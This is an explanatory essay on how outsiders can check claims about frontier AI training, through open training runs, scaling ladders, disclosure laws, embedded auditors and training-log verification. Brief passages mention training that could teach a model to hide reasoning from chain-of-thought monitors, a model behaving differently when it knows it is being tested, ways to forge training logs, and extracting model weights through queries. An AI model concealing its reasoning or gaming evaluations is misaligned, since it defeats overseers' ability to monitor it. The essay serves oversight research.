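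Other insiders' statements have held up too. Google researchers' experiments supported Schulman's warning that training a model on unfamiliar facts leads it to make things up. Hardwig would add that laypeople usually do worse by relying on their own judgment, since even a lesser expert's opinion is better than theirs.

Mistakes may not last long inside the industry, either. Engineers take what they know with them when they change employers, much as people carried knowledge of the laser from one laboratory to another. Shlegeris's estimate that inside information is worth only about 2.5 months suggests that most of it soon gets out, at least to people with good contacts. Competition also gives labs a reason to test each other's methods, because following a bad rule wastes a lot of money. DeepMind corrected Kaplan's rule by looking for a better way to use its own computers.

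This argument is good for claims that a competitor would lose money by getting wrong, but weaker for others. Once a company has a recipe that works, it has little reason to find out whether spending the same money on example answers would have produced an equally good chatbot. A company also can't find out whether a rival's scoring model has been given the chain of thought. Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge to another lab, often under contracts that stop them from making it public.

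## Testing claims with open training runs

Outsiders can also train models themselves. A few projects publish their data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model, so others can resume training from an earlier checkpoint with one thing changed. These models are much smaller than the strongest closed ones, so it isn't always clear what they show about frontier training.

### What a stranger can check

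The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has released some of the most complete open training runs. Ai2 published the data, code and recipes for Tülu 3, so anyone can rerun its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. But Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes data, code and checkpoints for every stage from pretraining on, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one branch, RL-Zero, Ai2 applied RL directly to the base model, so people can study RL without first training the model on SFT data generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models.

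The simplest way to use such a release is to compare the checkpoints from before and after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) makes this comparison using several Olmo and Tülu models. It shows when a behaviour appeared, but finding the cause requires changing the training. According to Ai2, the AI company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's preference data and then tested targeted fixes. Nobody outside OpenAI could trace o3's behaviour to its training data and test fixes in this way.

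In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call a model fully open only if everything used to make it is public, including any model it builds on, though they don't trace the origins of widely used public datasets. Tülu 3 fails this test because it builds on Llama. Olmo 3 is harder to judge because Qwen and DeepSeek models generated much of its supervised fine-tuning data. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own model from scratch without text from other models. Most of the work needed only a handful of GPUs, but their model just sorts search results, which is far easier than solving competition problems.

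Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, does its research in public from the beginning. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit. Before a large run, the team posts the design and a forecast of the final loss, then streams the results live. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. Nobody can adjust a posted forecast to fit the result, and the public log makes it hard to leave out failures.

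Marin also publishes the post-training attempts that failed. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a map of more than 100 versions of a model called Snowball, each with its data, code and design decisions. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models, and most of these checkpoints did worse than before on at least one benchmark. Researchers at Berkeley and in Jülich have run their own post-training experiments on Snowball. Open projects can also check each other's work. For example, Marin's public list of experiments includes a reproduction of Olmo 2's SFT stage.

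Sharing code as well as data seems to make AI papers easier to reproduce. In an earlier study cited by Coakley and colleagues, outsiders reproduced six of seven papers that came with both, but only five of 15 that came with data alone.

### What the runs cost and who pays

The largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token, so N in C ≈ 6ND is 23 billion. The next table compares this model with two sizes of Olmicro, a family of five small models that Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. The last column is based on a rent of $4 per GPU-hour.

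| Model | Operations | Hardware and time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro, 275 million parameters | 7 × 10²⁰ | 8 GPUs for a day | $800 |
| Olmicro, 2.7 billion parameters | 9 × 10²² | 128 GPUs for a week | $86,000 |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 768 GPUs for about 80 days | $6 million |

The hardware and times for Olmicro come from Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Those for Marin come from Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), and Marin's operation count comes from Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The rental costs exclude salaries, preparation and failed attempts.

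Marin's run used more than four times as much compute as Chinchilla's, so an open project could now repeat DeepMind's 2022 comparison at full size. By outside estimates, the largest closed runs of 2025 used several times 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times as many as Marin's. At Marin's efficiency and the same hardware rental price, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $650 million.

Open projects mostly rely on gifts and grants. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife provided the computing power. Marin trained its earlier models on chips lent by Google. Ai2 won $152 million from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation for open AI infrastructure, and its *Open by design* (2026) reports that the first systems were coming into use that May. Some universities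 temporarily give one team most of a shared cluster. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) describes a team that used such an arrangement to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 192 GPUs.

Both this support and the people doing the work can disappear. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* reports that at least ten Ai2 staff have left for Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. The institute's main funder also prefers applied AI to expensive model research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that a single researcher kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going for a summer.

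Someone without a grant can rent training by the job. Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, lets customers write their own SFT or RL experiments for open-weight models while the company runs the hardware. It trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a comparison of SFT and RL on Tinker might give different results with full training. Services for fine-tuning closed models are less useful because the customer doesn't know how the model has already been trained.

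### A fair test of "SFT can match RL"

A viewer of Nathan Lambert's online course asked whether to believe the papers in which a modified form of SFT matches RL. The viewer couldn't imagine it working on big models, because if it did, DeepSeek and the developers of GLM would already be doing it. Lambert answered in *Q&A 3* that both methods are "impossible to get around right now", although people can make great models mostly with SFT.

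That is informed opinion, but what companies do is weak evidence about what would have worked, especially if recipes partly follow fashion. An open project could run the experiment:

1. State the claim with a number that would refute it. For example, "for the same compute, SFT's average score on unseen tasks is at most 2 points below RL's". Publish this and the list of tests before training begins.
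2. Start from base models of similar size from at least three developers who publish their pretraining data. Olmo 3, Marin 8B and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, would do, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fourth family.
3. Give every method the same questions and, as far as possible, the same number of answers to each. Run SFT separately on solutions written by people, on the base model's own correct answers, and on answers from an RL-trained model.
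4. Match the compute, including the cost of writing the answers.
5. Allow each method the same number of trial runs to find good settings, including how long to train.
6. Repeat every final run with five random seeds.
7. Test on other subjects and on questions newer than the pretraining data, with one attempt and with many. Add a run with random rewards, since those alone improved some Qwen models.

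Public pretraining data lets the testers search for leaked questions. It also helps with a newer problem, which is that many developers finish pretraining with midtraining, a stage that uses carefully chosen data and may include worked reasoning. Lambert says midtraining and SFT are now almost indistinguishable in some ways. With Olmo 3, testers can start from a checkpoint saved before midtraining.

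Matching the compute of RL and SFT is hard because the totals depend on what is counted. At 2 operations per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on it, RL on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 64 billion operations per token. SFT takes 48 billion if the answers already exist. If a 32-billion-parameter model has to write them first, that adds 64 billion, and the first pass of SFT takes 112 billion, more than RL. If RL taught the larger model to reason, some of that RL arguably belongs in SFT's total too. The testers should publish the result under each way of counting, because which method wins may depend on it.

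The seeds determine how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose scores typically vary by one point from seed to seed. With five runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63 points

and a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either side. If SFT trails by 4 points, the whole interval lies beyond the 2-point limit, and the claim is refuted. If SFT trails by 0.3 points, the whole interval lies within the limit, and the claim holds for these models. If it trails by 2 points, nobody has won and the testers need more seeds. Without a limit fixed in advance, people could mistake a failure to find a difference for proof that the methods are equal. The list of tests has to be fixed too. With 20 independent benchmarks and no real difference, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%.

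This design combines five versions of the training with three base models and five seeds, for a total of 75 runs. If each run used eight answers of 4,000 tokens to each of 17,000 questions, the total would be around 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, about four times what it took to train the smallest Olmicro model. If each run used as many answers as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the total would be around 10²³, similar to the largest Olmicro model. Tuning would add to this, and generating answers uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, but a well-funded open project could afford it.

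Getting the human-written solutions would be the hard part. If a long, careful solution takes an hour, writing one for each of 17,000 questions would take a full-time writer more than eight years. A first experiment would probably have to use about a thousand questions, as s1 and LIMO did. Feuer also says that very little high-quality RL data is public and that open-source RL software is immature compared with the labs' own. An outsider might therefore find that SFT performs better because their RL is poor.

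### Measuring an effect at several sizes

A clean result at 8 billion parameters may not hold in a much larger model. To estimate the effect at that scale, researchers can use a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained by the same recipe. They measure the effect at each size, fit a line or curve, and extend it to the larger size.

Suppose SFT leads RL by 3 points at 1 billion parameters, by 2 at 3 billion and by 1 at 9 billion. The lead shrinks by one point each time the model triples in size, so a straight line has the methods level at 27 billion and RL a point ahead at 81 billion. But if each measured lead has a standard error of 0.63 points, the forecast for 81 billion has one of

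0.63 × √(1/3 + 3²/2) ≈ 1.4 points

Here the first 3 is the number of sizes tested, the second is the number of triplings from the middle size to the target, and the 2 measures how spread out the tested sizes are. The 95% interval runs from RL leading by 3.7 points to SFT leading by 1.7. The experiment would have shown a clear trend in small models, but not which method is better in the large one. The interval also assumes that the trend stays straight.

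Ladders have worked best for pretraining loss. The usual curve is

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about α matters more the further one extrapolates. If the estimate of α is off by 0.01, then at 300 times the compute the removable part of the loss will be off by a factor of 300^0.01, or about 6%. The same source warns that a change in the data or the optimiser can change the curve itself.

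Choosing the wrong curve can cause larger errors. Marin's Delphi suite has 81 small runs and seven larger ones, and outsiders have reused them to compare forecasting methods. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's forecasts of the larger runs' loss on a standard collection of texts were off by 0.018 on average. A Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149, about three times the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. A machine-learning method that corrected the formula was off by 0.009, but its developers already had the results of the large runs.

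Several curves may also fit the small runs almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) shows how to calculate the highest prediction among curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for this kind of extrapolation. The largest of the small models are especially valuable to the fit. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, readers can remove them and watch the predictions get worse and then collapse.

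Skills are harder to forecast than loss. In Delphi, accuracy on many benchmarks stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even as the model slowly gives more probability to the right answers. The team therefore forecasts that probability first, then converts it to accuracy. But *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a similar measure scales much less cleanly in post-trained models, which are the ones that matter for comparing SFT with RL. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) found that extra compute helps some domains more than others, so an average can also hide a reversal in one subject.

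### Where small results carried over

The usual objection to all this work is that small models may simply behave differently. In a few cases someone has checked.

Delphi is the clearest success. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team predicted the largest run's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than that run, and published the forecast beforehand. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the 129-billion-parameter model finished within 1% of its forecast, and Dial reports the same for Snowball. For a loss of 2.252, 1% is about 0.02, which is less than half the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Researchers could therefore use forecasts this accurate to detect a large mistake in a recipe, but might miss a modest one. Ai2 used the four smaller Olmicro models to predict the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. That was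 a much shorter extrapolation, since the largest model has only about twice as many parameters as the next largest.

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run will be harder to interpret. Open Athena published a forecast based on runs 300 times smaller, and Hall wrote in September that training was matching the predictions. But the team treated the forecast as a minimum and planned to keep improving the model during training, and it changed the data mixture partway through. A better result than predicted could therefore come from such improvements, even if the original forecast was poor.

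There have been failures too. When Marin scaled up its 8-billion-parameter recipe to 32 billion, the loss jumped far more often than it had in the smaller model. Trials at 70 billion parameters hadn't shown the problem, so size alone wasn't the cause. The team had to change the architecture during the run. DeepSeek's early RL experiments are more worrying, because a ladder of runs that stopped at 16 billion parameters would have predicted no benefit at 32 billion.

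Since then, Marin has used small runs to look for faults as well as to make forecasts. Dial describes a setting that looked fine in a small model until the team raised one learning rate. Raising it by 20% increased the largest spikes in update size from about 6 times the typical value to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased them to about 700 times. The team changed the design before the main run. According to Huxiu, the final ladder of four models, with between 1.6 billion and 27.7 billion parameters, used about 1% as much compute as the main run.

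Most of these successes are forecasts of one recipe's loss. A claim like "SFT can match RL" is about the difference between two recipes in skills that appear after post-training, which is harder to extrapolate from small runs to large ones. The best precedent is still the rule for balancing model size and data, which DeepMind found in small runs and confirmed with Chinchilla, but that rule was for pretraining. For post-training, small experiments are more reliable for refuting a universal claim, such as that random rewards always help, than for predicting which method a frontier lab should use.

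Technical reports from developers of large open-weight models fill part of this gap, because they describe recipes at sizes that few outsiders can test. Lambert and Timbers based their survey on such reports, but the reports usually leave out the comparison run. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's developers never mention a penalty for drifting from a reference model in their RL objective, so readers have to infer that they left it out. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports that pretraining took 33 days and used 17 trillion tokens. Other models generated over 8 trillion of those tokens, so an outsider who fine-tunes Trinity can't treat it as a model trained only on human-written text.

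## Disclosure, audits and verification of closed training

Open projects can test a general claim about a training method, but they can't show what happened in a particular closed run. For that, the lab has to release information, let an outsider inspect the run, or keep records that a third party can check.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of closed models must keep documentation of the number of parameters, the amount and origin of the training data, the computation used, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. For models released before August 2025, such as o3, developers have until August 2027 to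 comply.

With that documentation, an official could work out how far a lab exceeds twenty training tokens per parameter. But the Commission sees the documentation only on request and has to protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training content, which covers the main data sources and any models on the market that the developer used to generate data. An honest summary would help test claims about distillation.

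The Act is much less useful for checking claims about what training a model needed, because a developer has to explain why it chose RL but doesn't have to run the comparison that would justify the choice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is about catastrophic risk and requires little information about training. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but may redact trade secrets. Every three months they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a report, which the public can't read, on risks from models they use internally. Buck Shlegeris counts this as a weak form of transparency and can imagine stronger versions that would tell him some of what he wants to know about training.

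SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. That might cover a lab that lied about keeping training pressure off the chain of thought. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would probably not have applied to labs that broke their own rule by accident.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A strong model could therefore be exempt from the requirement for a public report. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

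McCandlish's figure also makes open experiments look more relevant. Marin's largest run used 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so a Claude model just below California's threshold would have used about 37 times as many. Outside estimates had suggested that the largest runs of 2025 used more than a hundred times as many as Marin's. But McCandlish's statement is the only evidence outsiders have for the figure.

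### Auditors inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

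The published list of commitments doesn't mention training records either. Whether an auditor sees them depends on each company's arrangements, and Anthropic has described its own in the most detail. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish some information, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It therefore began to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its conclusions.

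Six METR employees now have company hardware and desks at Anthropic. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. The value of the arrangement depends on how much Anthropic redacts. If METR concludes that the risk is low because of a fact about training that has been redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

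OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Auditors with that access could test some claims that nobody else can. They could check whether the inputs to a reward calculation included chains of thought, and they could find out how much RL a lab had used, which OpenAI withheld when Redwood Research reviewed its GPT-5.4 findings. They could also read the records of old comparison runs to see whether anyone had tuned the losing method properly. If the lab never ran the comparison, the auditors would need enough computing power to run it themselves.

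Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This would suit a specific claim such as "no reward model received the chain of thought in this run". Apollo is one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI, so it has a stake in embedded evaluation, but its study of o3's checkpoints is a good example of what a test of the finished model would have missed.

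### Safety cases, peer review and joint studies

Labs also disclose information without an audit. System cards mostly report how a finished model behaves, although Google used a similar document to disclose that it had accidentally penalized a model's reasoning during training. The lab decides what to include, so if a system card doesn't mention a problem, that is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

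A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one can require a lab to spell out a training claim it would otherwise leave vague. If the argument relies on people reading the model's chain of thought, it also depends on training not having taught the model to hide anything there. A critic can ask for evidence of this, but still needs access to judge whether that evidence is complete.

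Peer reviewers can ask for a missing experiment before a paper comes out, which makes them useful for checking claims about methods. The reviewers of DeepSeek's R1 paper got the company to add information about its training data. But reviewers rarely have the hardware to repeat a large run, and a company that dislikes their requests can publish on its own website instead.

In a joint study, outside researchers work with the lab's checkpoints, so they can measure how a trait changed during training, as Apollo and OpenAI did with o3. Joint studies can give clearer answers than audits because the researchers design an experiment around one question. But the lab chooses its partners and the checkpoints it shares, and researchers who hope to be invited back may hesitate to ask awkward questions.

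### The perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Labs normally keep such measurements secret. He acknowledged that this showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

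Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own loss curve, published in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table combines some of the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 凤凰网 reported them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
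|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The first three rows are the best public evidence so far of how much post-training matters at a frontier lab. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points. The rows also suggest that o1 started from GPT-4o's base model or from one about as strong. OpenAI hadn't said so when outsiders were trying to reproduce o1.

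The figures don't separate the effects of RL from those of SFT, or either from the effects of the extra computation that o1 and o3 use while answering. They also can't show whether RL added abilities or brought out existing ones, because nobody outside OpenAI can give the base models many attempts at the same problems.

Losses reported by different labs can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80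 and 0.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the labs would also have to use the same text.

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought this unlikely but noted that OpenAI had changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had admitted it had little unseen text to test on.

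Kaplan argued against using loss alone as a limit. A cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and it could push labs towards smaller base models with heavier RL. A lab could also make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining, and lose almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. So a reported loss is probably more trustworthy as a voluntary disclosure than as a legal limit.

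To support his argument, Kaplan released another result that outsiders couldn't have produced. Four Claude models went into post-training together, and those with stronger base models scored better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Scores ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested. The figures support Anthropic's side of the dispute, and there may be others that don't. He also proposed that embedded evaluators check such measurements on unreleased models.

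### Repeating part of a training run

An auditor who receives a training log still has to decide whether it is genuine. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check a log without repeating the whole run, so that developers could prove they had trained a model and hadn't stolen it.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records the settings and the examples used since the last one.
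2. The developer gives the verifier this log, with digital fingerprints of the data that would reveal a later change.
3. The verifier picks some intervals, loads the snapshot at the start of each, and repeats the training steps with the recorded data.
4. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the next snapshot. If they are close enough, the interval passes.

The weights won't match exactly, because chips round numbers and add them in slightly different orders. The verifier therefore has to allow some error.

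Checking a sample is much cheaper than repeating the run. If a share f of the intervals is false and the verifier checks r of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about

1 − (1 − f)^r

Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50. Checking 59 at random gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one false interval and takes 5.9% of the original computation. For a run that cost $650 million, the check would still cost about $38 million. If only one interval is false, the same check has a 5.9% chance of finding it. Storage adds to the cost. At 12 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and the optimiser's running averages, 1,000 snapshots of a model with 535 billion parameters would fill about 6.4 petabytes.

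The allowance for error is also a weakness, because a forger can construct snapshots that each pass the test without the training having taken place. Jia's group had argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training honestly, but others soon found ways that took less. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found attacks that took even less work and concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

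*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that makes training logs harder to forge. The developer commits in advance to the random order of the data. The method also relies on a model briefly predicting text better just after training on it. If a log lists a document in a certain interval, the next snapshot should show that improvement. These checks caught all the attacks known at the time, but new attacks could still succeed.

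The log could also leave out an entire run. Yonadav Shavit addressed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a scheme for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules in international agreements. It has three parts:

1. Firmware on AI chips occasionally records a snapshot of the weights in memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each run to show how training produced those weights. An inspector takes records from a sample of chips, matches them to the developer's log and has part of the training repeated, on hardware that both sides trust so that the model stays secret.
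3. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock of unmonitored chips.

If a chip's snapshot doesn't match any declared run, the developer has to explain the mismatch. But the scheme needs tamper-resistant firmware, physical inspections and reliable records of who owns the chips. Shavit presented it as a set of technical problems still to be solved. It also targets large runs, and could miss a small fine-tuning run that changed a model's character.

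RL makes verification more complicated because the model generates its own training data. A small rounding difference can change one token and then the rest of the answer. The verifier can avoid this by reusing the recorded answers and checking only the weight updates, but then needs a separate test to confirm that the model generated those answers.

A working version could test claims about what a lab did, such as how much RL it used or whether its SFT data included another model's answers. It wouldn't have caught the accidental training on chains of thought by itself, because an accurate log of a faulty run passes every check. Someone would still have to read the log and notice the fault. Verification also couldn't show that a stage was essential, because repeating the lab's run doesn't show what would have happened without that stage.

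### What a released model gives away

Outsiders can learn some things without the lab's help, for example by studying the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers often build a tokenizer by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, so the order of the merges contains information about the text they used to build it.

Suppose "t" followed by "h" makes up 3% of neighbouring pairs in English and 0.5% in code, while two spaces in a row make up 0.2% in English and 4% in code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, and c is the share of code in the text, then

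0.2(1 − c) + 4c ≥ 3(1 − c) + 0.5c

so code made up at least 44% of the text. Thousands of merges give thousands of such inequalities, which together narrow down the mixture.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Data Mixture Inference* to estimate that about 60% of the text used to train the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code, and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. These estimates are good evidence about the tokenizers' training data, but a developer may train the model itself on a different mixture. They also contain no information about post-training.

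Paid access to a model can reveal parts of its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, and the width of their internal state, for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder, so outsiders can't count on such methods working on later models.

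Inferences from test scores are less certain. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. He asked why the second speedup couldn't simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale RL later. Kaplan's figures have since made it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so its base models had also improved.

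### The costs of disclosure

A detail that helps outsiders check a claim may also help a competitor copy the method. If OpenAI had described RL on chains of thought in 2023, safety researchers could have studied it a year earlier, but other companies could also have built reasoning models sooner. People who think a leading lab would use its lead for safety work will see that faster competition as a serious drawback, while those who distrust the lab, or expect rivals to rediscover the method within months, will care less.

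Confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor reduces the risk that a lab's methods will spread, but doesn't remove it, because evaluators learn those methods much as the lab's engineers do, and some will later work elsewhere.

Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule while revealing little. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly on subjects such as usage policies rather than training. A lab that hasn't checked whether it trains against chains of thought can honestly answer "no" when asked. It would be more informative to ask in what share of RL episodes the scoring code received the reasoning, and how the lab measured that share.

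Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that a lab may reasonably refuse to disclose alone. Suppose a lab loses 3 points of advantage by publishing its recipe and gains 4 from seeing a rival's. If two labs both publish, each gains 1 point, but if only one does, it loses 3 and the other gains 4. Each lab therefore does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both published than if neither did. An altruistic lab has a similar problem if it expects to lose ground to a less careful competitor.

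A law covering both labs would change this calculation, as would a deal in which each publishes only if the other does. The exchange of loss curves came close to such a deal, although OpenAI had no guarantee that Anthropic would follow. But a loss curve reveals much less than a post-training recipe, so publishing one first is less risky.
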